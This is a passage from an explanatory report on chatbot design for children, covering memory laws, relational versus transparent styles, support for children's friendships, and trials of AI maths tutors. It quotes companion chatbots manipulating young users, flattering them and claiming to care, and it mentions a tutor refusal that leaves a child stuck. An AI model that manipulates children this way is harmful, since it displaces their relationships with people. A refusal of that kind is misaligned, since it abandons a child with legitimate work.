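Memory could also make things worse. If the chatbot greets the child by asking how they feel about Grandpa today, it brings up the death when the child may want to think about something else. It also gives the impression that it has been worrying overnight. A good target would let the chatbot use what it remembers to avoid hurting the child, but not to be the first to mention the death.

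In New York, the chatbot could ask every child, "Who would you like to put on your tree?", since any child may have lost a relative. If this child mentions the death again on Tuesday, the chatbot can respond to what the child says then. It should admit that it can't use the earlier conversation, without pretending to remember it or acting as if it never happened.

An 11-year-old with dyslexia tells an AI tutor that long paragraphs are hard to read. New York's rule would probably stop the tutor from using that information the next day, so the child would have to explain it again at every session, which is tiresome and, for some children, embarrassing. The law's exemption for narrow research or technical tools probably wouldn't help, for the reasons discussed earlier.

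The rule covers only information "acquired from the user", so a parent or school could perhaps get around it by entering "short paragraphs, read aloud" in the tutor's settings without naming the diagnosis. This may not be legal if the adult who sets up the account also counts as a user.

California leaves more to parents. Under the July version of SB 1119, a chatbot would delete conversations within 48 hours unless a parent consented to persistent memory. The signed law also lets only a parent change the default memory setting. This would solve the tutor's problem if the parent knows about the setting, but a parent who turns memory on to help with spelling may also be letting the chatbot remember the child's secrets.

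Dividing memory by purpose would be better. A tutor could keep what it needs for lessons and let personal confidences expire, and the child could see and delete both. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi likewise recommend that users be able to inspect, correct and delete what a companion remembers. Their study also suggests that any memory rule has limits, because a teenager who pastes a biography into each new chat can recreate much of the shared past. In New York, that information would then count as part of the current session.

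### An apparent self

The experiment by Kim and colleagues gives the most direct evidence on how an apparent self affects adolescents. The researchers registered their plan in advance and recruited the 284 families online in the United States. Parents and children separately read the two scripts, in random order. Both scripts were about a pupil whose project group had ignored their ideas, and both encouraged the pupil to talk to the group.

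In the relational version, the chatbot said it was proud of the pupil and had "got your back". In the transparent version, it said AI doesn't experience feelings and talked about how "many students" feel. The children rated each chatbot from 1 to 5.

| Children's rating | Relational | Transparent | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 | Yes |
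| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 | Yes |
| Likeable | 4.39 | 3.78 | Yes |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 | Yes |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 | No |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the two styles seemed similarly helpful, but the gap in helpfulness (0.41) was larger than the gap in trust (0.31), which was significant. The children may well have found the relational version a little more helpful.

The children were asked which chatbot they would choose, and 66.8% picked the relational one, 13.8% picked the transparent one and 19.4% said both were equally good. Among parents choosing for their child, the figures were 53.4%, 28.8% and 17.8%. These percentages leave out people who wanted neither chatbot or weren't sure. With them included, about 60% of children and half of parents chose the relational chatbot.

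Part of the difference between parents and children may come from the questionnaire. The parents' answer options described the chatbots as a friendly "best-friend" and an honest "helper", while the children's options said only Chatbot A and Chatbot B. These descriptions gave parents who were worried about AI friends a hint that the children didn't get. Even so, about half of the parents chose the "best-friend".

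Children who preferred the relational version had weaker family relationships, according to their parents. They scored 46.6 on a scale where 50 is typical, against 51.9 for those who preferred the transparent version and 50.7 for those who liked both equally. Their peer relationships were weaker than those of children who liked both, but not significantly weaker than the transparent group's. They also reported more stress and anxiety than the transparent group. These are moderate differences between groups that were mostly near the average, and a single survey can't show what caused them. But they suggest that a relational style appeals most to children who have more reason to rely on it.

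The experiment relied on short scripts and a single, fairly mild scenario. The two versions also differed in several ways at once. The transparent chatbot disclosed that it was an AI, but it also sounded stiff, as in "While AI doesn't experience feelings, it knows being ignored can be upsetting". The pupil's day was "awful" in the relational version but only "wasn't good" in the transparent one. Children may have disliked the stiffness rather than the honesty. In their written comments, several said they appreciated the transparent chatbot's honesty about emotions.

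The relational version also flattered the pupil, saying "Your ideas matter so much" without having heard any. When the pupil said the group didn't seem to care, it replied, "But I care". This reply accepted the pupil's belief about the classmates and offered the chatbot as an alternative to them.

### Personal opinions

New York's law also bans outputs framed as the chatbot's "personal opinions or emotional appeals", even when the child asks for them. The ban on emotional appeals is easy to defend, since it covers the guilt-inducing tactics described earlier. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users cast them aside.

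The case against chatbots giving opinions is weaker. If a child asks, "Do you think my poem is good?", the chatbot can avoid giving an opinion by saying that the image of the frozen swing is vivid and the last rhyme is forced. This is better feedback than "I love it!", so the ban does little harm here. Similarly, a tutor can replace "I think you did a great job" with "That's right, and you showed every step."

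But "I think" can also express uncertainty. A cautious company might remove it everywhere, which would make its chatbot sound surer than it should. Impersonal wording can also make a judgement seem more authoritative than it is. The transparent chatbot in Kim and colleagues' experiment told the pupil that "research shows" sharing feelings helps teamwork, without naming any research. It would be better to ban claims to a personal stake, such as "I'd be so disappointed if you quit", and let the chatbot give tentative judgements with reasons.

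### A warm reply that claims no relationship

When the pupil in the experiment said it felt as if the group didn't care, the relational chatbot called this frustrating and added, "But I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." The company can't guarantee the last part, since an outage, an update or a new age limit could break the promise. A warm reply could instead be:

> That sounds really frustrating, especially after you made the effort to speak up. Maybe they didn't care, or maybe they were rushing and missed it. I can't tell from here. Which idea did you most want them to hear?

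This reply keeps the sympathy and gives the pupil credit for something they did. It leaves open what the classmates were thinking, and shows interest in the pupil's ideas by asking about them. The chatbot doesn't claim to care or promise to be there, and uses "I" only to admit what it doesn't know. The reply would probably be acceptable even in New York, because the remark about frustration responds directly to what the pupil said.

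Kim and colleagues' experiment had no version like this, so we can't tell from it whether children would like it as much. They recommend testing individual cues separately. Researchers could write four versions of the conversation, warm or plain and with or without claims to care, and let children talk to them over several weeks. If children found the warm version just as comforting without the claims, makers could drop the claims with little loss to the child.

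## Supporting a child's relationships with people

A chatbot can help a child get on with their friends without posing as a friend itself. Suppose a 12-year-old writes that their best friend has sat at a different lunch table all week. The chatbot could help the child find out what is wrong rather than offer itself as better company.

| Behavioural target | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage contact with friends and trusted adults | "Is there someone who knows you both?" | "You've got me to eat lunch with." |
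| Help rehearse a hard conversation | Plays the friend, including an answer the child won't like | Plays a friend who apologises at once |
| Never ask for secrecy | Leaves the child free to show the chat to anyone | "Let's keep this between us." |
| Never claim to understand the child better than people do | "I only know what you've told me." | "She never got you the way I do." |
| Leave room for others in play | Offers a sister the next turn in the story | Talks over her |

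The failures are realistic. The Reporter for Kids describes user tests in which a companion chatbot said, "Don't let what others think dictate how much we talk." The new laws in California and New York prohibit some of these failures but don't require the helpful replies.

The target applies when a child mentions a person or seems to need one. If a child asks why volcanoes erupt, the AI doesn't need to suggest talking to a friend.

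Supporting a child's relationships takes more than referring the child to someone else. "Talk to a trusted adult" is often good advice, but the child may not know which adult to choose, how to begin or what to do if the adult laughs. A supportive chatbot helps with those problems. For a problem with a friend at the lunch table, it might suggest talking to the friend alone, help the child find a first sentence that isn't an accusation, and discuss what to do if the friend just shrugs. A bare referral is easier for a company to build and defend, but in an ordinary quarrel it mostly ends the conversation. In an emergency, a quick referral may be exactly right.

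### Displacement, compensation and practice

There are three main hypotheses about how chatbots affect children's relationships. The displacement hypothesis is that a chatbot takes time or trust that would otherwise go to people. The social compensation hypothesis is that children turn to a chatbot because they lack company or support. The practice hypothesis is that children try out social skills on a chatbot and then use them with people.

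| Hypothesis | What it predicts | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Contact with people falls after chatbot use rises | Children randomly given a chatbot see or confide in friends less than children without one |
| Compensation | Use rises after a loss, such as a house move, and falls once the child makes friends | Repeated surveys in which loneliness comes before use |
| Practice | Children who rehearse do better with people afterwards | Observers who don't know which children rehearsed rate their real conversations more highly |

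More than one of these can be true of the same child. A girl who changes schools might start chatting with an AI because she has no friends there (compensation), and then feel less need to make any (displacement). *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* proposes a similar mixture, in which support from a chatbot comforts lonely students but may also be linked to more discomfort around people, and so to more loneliness later.

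### What studies of minors have found

The best-supported explanation of which minors confide in chatbots is that they are compensating for a lack of support from people. The evidence that chatbots displace children's relationships with people is weaker, and hardly anyone has tested whether practicing with a current chatbot helps children relate to people.

Common Sense Media found in March 2026 that 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Like the survey's other loneliness figures, these can't show whether the loneliness or the heavy use came first, and something else, such as bullying, could cause both. Chatbots could even be making children less lonely, just as painkillers relieve headaches even though people who take them have more headaches than people who don't.

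*Do chatbots fill a social void?* (Dolan, 2025) describes a Danish survey by Arthur Herbener and Malene Damholdt of 1,599 students at 15 high schools. Of these students, 234 said they had had a friend-like conversation with a chatbot in the past month. But when the researchers read the students' descriptions, they found that most of these conversations were practical. Only 39 students (2.4% of the sample) had used a chatbot for social or supportive talk. These 39 were lonelier and felt less supported than both non-users and practical users. They tended to start chatting when they felt lonely or low, which is consistent with using chatbots to make up for a lack of company or support, though the chats may also have made them feel worse.

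Statistical adjustment doesn't solve the problem either. The University of Ottawa reports that clinical-level emotional difficulties were 26% more common among students who used AI for emotional support, even after researchers accounted for loneliness and other factors. Those difficulties could still have led the students to use AI. And if AI use harms students partly by making them lonely, adjusting for loneliness would hide some of that harm.

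AI companions rarely seem to replace teenagers' friends entirely. Among the teenage companion users Robb and Mann surveyed, 80% spent more time with friends than with AI companions, and only 6% spent more time with the companions. However, Robb and Mann asked about current time use, not whether it had changed, so a teenager who had gone from 20 hours a week with friends to 10 could still be in the 80%.

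Chatbots may more often displace people as confidants. A third of the users had discussed something important with an AI companion instead of a person, though half of them had done so only once or twice. Nobody asked whether they would otherwise have told a person, and the chatbot displaced no one if they would have kept it to themselves.

Studies that follow people over time could help, but the most relevant ones are of adults. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, those who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. The researchers interpret this as support for the idea that chatbot use displaces time with people.

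The effect on wellbeing would be tiny even if that interpretation were right. A standard deviation is a common measure of how much people differ. People whose use was one standard deviation more intense spent, on average, 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. Each additional standard deviation of time with others was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations more wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers asked about time with others only in the second survey, so it is unclear whether it fell at all. The same pattern would appear if the heavier users had had few friends all along. Also, 63% of the original participants dropped out, and the heaviest users were among the least likely to return.

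Other studies of adults give some support to both sides. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people with smaller social networks were slightly more likely to use chatbots for companionship, but didn't use them more intensively overall. PsyPost reports that Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who ran the 12-month study of loneliness described earlier, suspect that easy conversations with AI crowd out more rewarding ones with people.

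Random assignment can separate the effects of chatbots from the traits of the people who seek them out. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to chat with a companion chatbot or play word games every day for three weeks. Overall, chatting made no significant difference to their social health or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Three weeks of assigned chatting is weak evidence of what happens when someone chooses to chat for a year. Nobody seems to have run a comparable trial with minors.

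Many minors use chatbots to practise social skills. Saferinternet.at's *AI chatbots as everyday companions for young people* (2026) surveyed 500 people aged 11 to 17 in Austria and found that 23% used chatbots to practise for conversations with real people. Common Sense Media found that 40% of the children who used AI had practised conversations or social skills with it. The figure was 47% among those who found it harder to make friends and 37% among those who didn't find it hard at all, so the children most interested in practice may also be those who need it most.

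Whether the practice works is much less clear. Robb and Mann report that 39% of companion users had applied skills from their chats in real life, most often starting a conversation (18%). Girls reported applying skills more often than boys (45% against 34%). But the survey had no answer option for teenagers who had practised a skill and never used it, or had used it and it went badly. The 39% is therefore closer to a count of teenagers who practise than to a success rate.

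### What an agreeable partner may not teach

Friends get bored, want a turn and sometimes say no. Scientific American points out that AI companions are rarely jealous or resentful, but that they won't teach a teenager what to do when a friend drops them for "a new best friend".

Repairing a relationship is probably the hardest of these skills to learn from a chatbot. In the 1980s, the American psychologist Edward Tronick found that even healthy pairs of mothers and babies were out of step most of the time, but repeatedly got back in step. Older children do something similar with words. After a quarrel, a child has to notice that the friend is hurt, apologise and wait, and the friend may not accept the apology. A chatbot will carry on with the conversation whether or not the child apologises, so the child doesn't risk being rejected.

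A chatbot would be more useful for rehearsal if developers made it disagree. If a child practises saying "You left me out", the chatbot could play a friend who answers, "You left me out first." The child can then work out a reply in private. But a child who dislikes the chatbot's answer can start again, which isn't possible with a real friend. Rehearsal therefore prepares children better for choosing their words than for coping with someone's reaction.

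The experts Neugnot-Cerioli consulted valued such friction between people, and trusted AI systems with a clear purpose more than open-ended companions. But not all friction is good for children. A child learns very little of value from being bullied every day, and one who has had a miserable day at school may need an hour of easy company. The value of friction is a reason not to replace people with chatbots, but it doesn't mean chatbots should be unpleasant.

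Many parents want to teach their children social and emotional skills themselves. An article on BOLD, a website about children's learning, describes interviews with parents in Norway, Japan and the United States who worried about outsourcing this to machines. Some Norwegian parents also complained that voice assistants don't say "please" and "thank you", and feared that their children's manners would suffer.

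### Whether habits carry over

*Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (Hiniker, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether children pick up ways of talking from machines, using an invented habit that no child could already have. On a tablet, 22 children aged 5 to 10 chatted with an animated character controlled by a hidden researcher. The character explained that it sometimes talked very slowly, and that saying "bungo" would speed it up. All the children learned to do this, 14 of them without a reminder.

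Then other speakers slowed down too, without mentioning the word.

| Who spoke slowly | Children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|
| A second character | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| A parent in the laboratory | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| A parent at home, usually within a day | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| An unfamiliar researcher | 4 of 22 (18%) |

The children said the word matter-of-factly to the characters, but 11 of the 13 who said it to a parent in the laboratory turned it into a joke. One girl grinned and told her mother, "You're not a robot, mama!" When the researcher asked a question slowly, most children waited politely for it to end.

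Hiniker and colleagues conclude that children pick up such routines quickly but adapt them to the listener. That should reassure parents who fear that a child who orders a smart speaker around will do the same to a grandmother. But the researcher always talked with the child after the parent had, and slowed down for only three questions, so some children may have tired of the game or had too few chances to play it. The study also lasted one session and taught a harmless nonsense word. A child who talks to a chatbot every day for a year could pick up something less obvious, such as expecting others always to be interested.

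### Toys and shared play

Toys that run on language models can give children practice in some bad habits. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) gave three of Curio's toys, including Gabbo, to eight children aged 6 to 11, who played in small groups. The toys often kept talking when the children wanted them to stop. One boy said "Go to bed" instead of "go to sleep", the command for switching a toy off, and the toy carried on. He complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times".

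One child first asked politely for a different song, then said "stop" several times, then tried "go to sleep". Another group ended up shouting at a toy, shaking it and banging it. Nobody tested whether the children would treat a brother or sister this way, and the bungo study suggests they might well not. Still, children would be more likely to stay polite with a toy that stops when they ask nicely.

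The toys also gave the children something to do together. They compared what they had found, corrected each other and worked as a group to get a song out of a silent toy. These children were used to working together in a university design team, with adults helping everyone get a turn. Two children alone in a bedroom might have fought over the toy instead.

Younger children had similar trouble. Researchers filmed 14 of them playing with the AI toy Gabbo at children's centres in London, according to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*. The toy sometimes ignored interruptions and mistook a parent's voice for the child's. It was also poor at play involving several people and at pretend play. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject.

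When a three-year-old told the AI toy Gabbo "I'm sad", it misheard and replied that it was "a happy little bot". A parent in the room can step in at such moments and comfort the child. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, worries that children will take their feelings to a toy instead of a grown-up and get no comfort from either. The researchers advise parents to join in when their children play with the toy and to keep it in a shared family space.

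Some parents like the idea of joining their children's play with AI. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (2026) interviewed ten American parents, who saw AI-supported pretend play as a game the family could play together. They were responding to a description rather than a product, and their children might not have wanted to play that way.

A toy could leave room for other people in fairly simple ways. It could stop whenever someone asks it to in ordinary words, stay quiet while people talk to each other, and leave gaps in a story for them to fill. Dezeen (2026) reports that Gabbo struggled to tell speakers apart, but a toy doesn't need to recognise voices to ask, "Whose turn is it?" The children can work that out themselves, which is useful practice in taking turns.

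### When people are unsafe or absent

Suppose a 10-year-old tells a chatbot that their father hits them. Asking "Have you told your mum or dad?" could send the child back to the danger, and automatically alerting the father could be worse. The chatbot should say that it isn't the child's fault, ask whether they are safe now, and help them choose an adult outside the home to tell. A teacher or school nurse is often a better choice than an aunt who might ring the father to hear his side.

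The child may freeze when it is time to speak to a teacher, so the chatbot can suggest a short opening, such as "Something is happening at home and I need help." It should also explain that the teacher may have to tell other people in order to help. A child who expects secrecy and doesn't get it may not confide in anyone again. If the first adult dismisses the child, the chatbot should help the child find another to tell.

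This case also complicates the rule against secrecy. Websites for victims of domestic abuse often have a quick-exit button and explain how to clear the browsing history. A chatbot that gave a child the same advice might break the California and New York rules against encouraging a child to hide chatbot use. It could instead tell the child, "Anyone who can open this account may be able to read what you write here," and let the child decide what is safe to type.

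A gay 15-year-old may believe that their parents would throw them out if they knew. A chatbot that assumed openness with parents was always good might urge the teenager to tell them. But it cannot know how the parents would react, and a wrong guess could leave the teenager without a home. It should not urge the teenager to tell them, or promise that the parents will eventually be accepting.

The chatbot must not ask for secrecy, but the teenager doesn't have to tell anyone anything. The chatbot can leave that decision to the teenager and still help them find support. In a 2019 survey by the Trevor Project, an American charity for LGBTQ young people, respondents with at least one accepting adult were 40% less likely to report a suicide attempt in the past year. That adult doesn't have to be a parent. The survey can't prove that having an accepting adult caused the difference.

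A chatbot might help a teenager think about which cousin or teacher would be kind and keep the conversation private, and then rehearse what to say. Rehearsing with a simulated parent is riskier, because if the simulated father is understanding after three messages, the teenager may expect the same of the real one without good reason.

A chatbot's patience and predictability may let some autistic children practice conversation when they otherwise couldn't. Hiniker and colleagues cite a study in which autistic children who had interacted with a social robot then spoke and interacted more with other people than a comparison group did. In another study, a conversational character helped autistic children respond to what their partner had said and introduce more topics. Both systems were built for a specific teaching purpose, unlike most companion apps. Şahin suggests that practice with AI could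 also make shy children more confident with their peers, but offers no data.

Children with extra needs may also be more drawn to chatbots for company. Neugnot-Cerioli cites British figures from Internet Matters in which 35% of children, and 50% of those with special educational needs or certain health conditions, said talking to a chatbot felt like talking to a friend.

Suppose an autistic 11-year-old can talk to a chatbot about trains for an hour. A classmate would probably want to change the subject sooner. If the child wants to practise noticing when someone wants to change the subject, the chatbot could agree to drop hints and see whether the child spots them. A parent or teacher could then arrange a short chat with one classmate.

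The goal shouldn't be to make the child act less autistic. In 2012 the British sociologist Damian Milton argued that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, so it is unfair to treat the autistic person as the only one with something to learn. Joining a railway club might help this child more than months of rehearsing small talk.

Suppose a 14-year-old is awake at midnight after an argument with a friend, and everyone else in the house is in bed. Advice to talk to someone they trust won't help until morning. The chatbot can listen, help the child work out what happened, and draft a message, which the child will probably need to make less angry before sending it the next day. Then it should encourage the child to sleep, since another hour of conversation is unlikely to help repair the friendship.

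The chatbot should also check whether the problem can wait. Children may assume a parent would be furious at being woken, but many parents would much rather be woken than have a frightened child sit up alone. If the child is in danger, the chatbot should direct them to emergency help straight away.

Some children have nobody to talk to in the daytime either. A realistic first step might be to stay behind for five minutes with a teacher they like, or to join a club where they can take part without talking much. It could take weeks for either to give them someone to talk to. If a chatbot refused to talk to them in the meantime, hoping to push them towards people, they would have no one at all.

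## Supporting effort in learning

More teenagers use chatbots for schoolwork than for company, and with schoolwork too, a reply that pleases a child can leave the child less able to manage alone. When a child is practising a skill, the usual goal is for the chatbot to help with the next step instead of doing the work, on the grounds that the child benefits from doing it.

### Effort that teaches and effort that obstructs

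Trying to remember something, which psychologists call retrieval practice, fixes it in memory better than reading it again. In a 2006 experiment by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, students read a short passage and then either reread it or wrote down what they could remember. The students who reread it recalled slightly more after five minutes (81% against 75%) but less after a week (42% against 56%).

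The psychologist Robert Bjork calls such obstacles desirable difficulties, because they make practice slower or less accurate but improve what the learner remembers later. Mixing different kinds of problem is another example. In 2007, Doug Rohrer and Kelli Taylor taught college students to find the volumes of four unusual solids. Students who practised one solid at a time got 89% of the practice problems right, against 60% for those who practised them in mixed order. On a test a week later, the first group scored 20% and the mixed group 63%. Good practice scores can therefore be misleading, and a fair trial of a chatbot has to test pupils afterwards without the chatbot.

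Difficulty only helps if the learner can overcome it. According to The Hechinger Report, students get bored when problems are too easy and frustrated when they are too hard. Scaffolding is help that lets a learner do the next step, and the helper withdraws it as the learner's skill grows. David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the term in 1976, after studying how a tutor helped 3- to 5-year-olds build a wooden pyramid. Scaffolding works on tasks that a child can't yet do alone but can do with help. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the range of these tasks the zone of proximal development.

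Some effort doesn't help a child learn. A child studying fractions learns from finding a common denominator, but not from retyping "3/4" because the app misread it or puzzling over a vague hint. Searching for a method that nobody has taught them is often wasted effort too. In the 1980s, John Sweller and Graham Cooper found that beginners in algebra learned faster from studying worked examples than from solving the same problems themselves. A full solution can therefore be a good lesson for a beginner, even though it would be a shortcut for a child who could have managed without it.

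### Answers, hints or no AI

The best-known trial, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), took place in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then took an exam on very similar problems without help.

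Only the practice period differed between classes. Some students had "GPT Base", which worked like ChatGPT did at the time. Others had "GPT Tutor", which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but had instructions to give hints and never the full solution. The rest had their notes and textbook.

| Group | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
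| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Students with ordinary access did better than the textbook group in practice but scored about 5 percentage points lower in the exam, or 17% of the textbook group's score. Those with the hint-giving tutor did far better in practice and about the same in the exam, so the hints avoided the harm but didn't help students learn more than they would have with a textbook.

The harm probably came from copying. The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and the answer it gave was right only about half the time. Its mistakes lowered students' practice scores but didn't appear to carry over to the matching exam problems, as they might have if students had studied the faulty solutions. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, but a student who copies a correct answer doesn't learn much either. Students with GPT Base didn't think they had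 learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had.

Three features of the trial limit what it can show. The exam came straight after practice, so it didn't measure what students remembered a week later. Practice scores counted towards final grades, which gave students a good reason to copy. And the two chatbots differed in more than how readily they gave answers. The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reproduces the prompts. GPT Tutor's included the correct solution and a list, supplied by teachers, of common student mistakes. GPT Base had neither and was prompted to follow the student's instructions carefully.

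### Sierra Leone and Tennessee

A trial in Sierra Leone had better results. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and the organisation Fab AI, covered 1,763 students aged 13 or older in 48 seventh- and eighth-grade maths classes. For eight weeks, half the classes used Guided Learning, a mode of Google's chatbot Gemini that mostly asks questions, in two of their four weekly lessons. Teachers prepared and introduced these lessons, students worked in pairs on a shared device, and then the class discussed what it had learned. The other classes had their usual lessons.

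The Gemini classes finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49. Students who started out stronger in maths gained more. In an appendix, eighth-graders gained about 0.35 standard deviations, while seventh-graders did slightly worse than seventh-graders without Gemini. Only 16 of the classes were in seventh grade, so that result may not hold elsewhere, but it is a reason not to expect the average gain in every classroom. Google was testing its own product, though an outside firm wrote and scored the tests.

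In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied pupils who were behind in maths at 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two school years. In randomly chosen grades, pupils spent their daily remedial sessions on Khan Academy's exercises, where they could open the AI tutor Khanmigo with one click. Khanmigo offered hints and questions but not answers. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, many of which used practice software without a chatbot.

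Pupils in the Khan Academy grades gained an extra 0.06 standard deviations a year on average, and 0.08 in the second year. For a pupil who took part throughout the second year, the estimated gain was 0.14. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, emphasised this last figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. It is a reasonable estimate for the whole programme, but similar gains have come from Khan Academy without AI, and pupils hardly used the AI tutor. Although 96% tried it, the typical pupil wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or any reasoning. Most of the rest were bare answers, clicks on suggested prompts, or messages such as "idk". Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology can already tutor a motivated student well, but that most students don't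 use it that way.

A second experiment in the same district better isolates the AI's effect. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) had more than 6,000 pupils in grades 6 to 8 practise for one lesson on software built for the study. After a mistake, half the pupils saw a worked solution, while an AI tutor took the other half through the problem step by step. Pupils with the AI tutor worked more slowly but were more likely to get their next attempt right.

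The software also required some pupils to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Among pupils without the AI tutor, this rule raised the share who did so by 29 percentage points, but it made no clear difference to scores on a test a week later. Among pupils under the rule, those with the AI tutor scored about 3 points higher than those without it on the first type of problem they had practised, though the difference was only marginally significant. The trial lasted only one lesson, but it suggests that a worked solution after a mistake is nearly as good as a guided conversation.

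### Questions during a story

The pupils in these maths trials were all aged about 11 or older. For younger children, the best evidence comes from studies of reading aloud. In dialogic reading, an adult stops during a story to ask the child questions and responds to the answers. *Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children’s story comprehension via enhancing engagement*, by Ying Xu, who also worked on the Elinor studies, and colleagues, tested whether a machine could do this. The researchers randomly assigned 117 children aged 3 to 6 to hear a story from an adult or a conversational agent, either with or without questions.

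The agent's questions improved children's understanding of the story about as much as an adult's did. Children also talked more about the story and made fewer irrelevant remarks. In an earlier experiment by Xu's group, 90 children of the same ages understood a story equally well with either partner, but they gave the adult fuller and more relevant answers. A child who needs practice talking may therefore get more from a person.

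Cheng, Yin and colleagues, in *Chatbot dialogic reading boosts comprehension for Chinese kindergarteners with higher language skills*, found that a chatbot and a person gave similar support to 148 children from less well-off families in Beijing. The gain in comprehension was among children whose language skills were already stronger.

A reading partner gets a child to make an effort without withholding anything, because the child hasn't asked for an answer. Answering a question like "Why do you think the fox ran away?" takes a little recall and feels like part of the story.

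### Why the results differ

| Trial | Adult's part | Use of the AI | What the AI withheld | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Taught first, then supervised | Short exchanges, mostly for answers | Nothing | Worse than no AI |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Taught first, then supervised | Longer exchanges | Full solutions | Same as no AI |
| *Teaching with Gemini* | Planned and led each lesson | About 15 hours per class | Most solutions | Better than usual lessons |
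| Oreopoulos and Low | Ran small remedial groups | Little, and mostly brief | Answers | Slightly better than usual lessons |

Whether the AI withheld answers matters most in the Turkish trial, where it is the clearest difference between the two chatbots. Withholding answers can't explain why the Sierra Leone trial had better results than the Tennessee trial, because the tutors in both mainly gave hints.

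How much students used the chatbots is a better explanation. In Sierra Leone the lesson was built around the chatbot, and 69% of students had at least the 12 hours the researchers had asked for. In Tennessee a pupil could finish a session without writing to Khanmigo. Khanmigo may not be unusual. LA School Report describes an AI tutoring programme that pupils used for about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, instead of completing the two 30-minute sessions they were supposed to.

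Teachers probably account for much of that difference in use. They wrote the opening questions in Sierra Leone and helped pairs who couldn't think what to ask. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial that Google and the maths platform Eedi ran with 165 pupils in British secondary schools. Adults played a large part there too. Human tutors checked the messages from Google's model before pupils saw them, so the trial tested a person and an AI working together. Pupils who had this help solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, against 60.7% for those with human tutors alone.

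The comparison group matters as well. Qualified teachers are scarce in rural Sierra Leone, and Oreopoulos and Low note that learning software has tended to help most where it replaces weak teaching. In Tennessee, many comparison pupils already had decent practice software. The Sierra Leone trial introduced pair work and carefully planned lessons along with Gemini, so some of the gain may have come from those.

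### Study modes in ordinary chatbots

The three largest American laboratories now offer settings that work somewhat like GPT Tutor: Anthropic's Learning Mode, OpenAI's Study Mode and Google's Guided Learning. *TeachLM* (2025), which proposes training models on records of real tutoring instead, argues that these modes usually respond to a confused student by rephrasing the problem, without finding out what caused the confusion.

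A bigger weakness is that students can generally choose whether to use study modes. When OpenAI launched Study Mode in July 2025, students could turn it off mid-conversation. In *AI at School*, a review of ChatGPT's version, Hamsa Bastani distinguishes typical students from the highly motivated ones who want to learn rather than "get an A". The motivated students are the most likely to turn on such a mode, but perhaps need it least. In Sierra Leone, the researchers limited students' accounts to Guided Learning. Schools can do the same with their own accounts, and companies could give parents a similar lock for homework time.

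### A 10-year-old asks for 3/4 + 1/6

The simplest reply is "11/12." A fuller one adds the method: "Change both to twelfths. That's 9/12 + 2/12 = 11/12." Both are correct. The second would teach a child who stopped to read it, but a child with nine more sums to do will probably just copy the answer and paste in the next question.

A chatbot could also refuse and say, "I can't do your homework for you. Try again, or ask your teacher." The chatbot then avoids doing the exercise for the child, but the child is still stuck and has no teacher there to ask.

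In a scaffolded reply, the AI system first finds out what the child has done. Suppose the child added the top numbers together and the bottom numbers together and got 4/10, a common mistake.

| The tutor asks | The child works out | A smaller hint, if needed |
|---|---|---|
| "What have you got so far?" | 4/10 | "A guess is fine." |
| "Is 4/10 more than a half? Is 3/4?" | The total is smaller than one of its parts, so it must be wrong | Show 4/10 and 3/4 as bars |
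| "Quarters and sixths are different sizes. Which number is in both the 4 and the 6 times tables?" | 12 (24 would work too) | Count up: 4, 8, … and 6, … |
| "How many twelfths make one quarter? And three quarters?" | 3, then 9, so 3/4 = 9/12 | Cut each quarter of a bar into three |
| "How many twelfths make one sixth?" | 2, so 1/6 = 2/12 | Cut each sixth into two |
| "All the pieces are the same size now. How many are there?" | 9/12 + 2/12 = 11/12 | "You have nine twelfths. Add two more." |
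| "Can you do 2/3 + 1/5 on your own?" | 10/15 + 3/15 = 13/15 | Return to the times tables |

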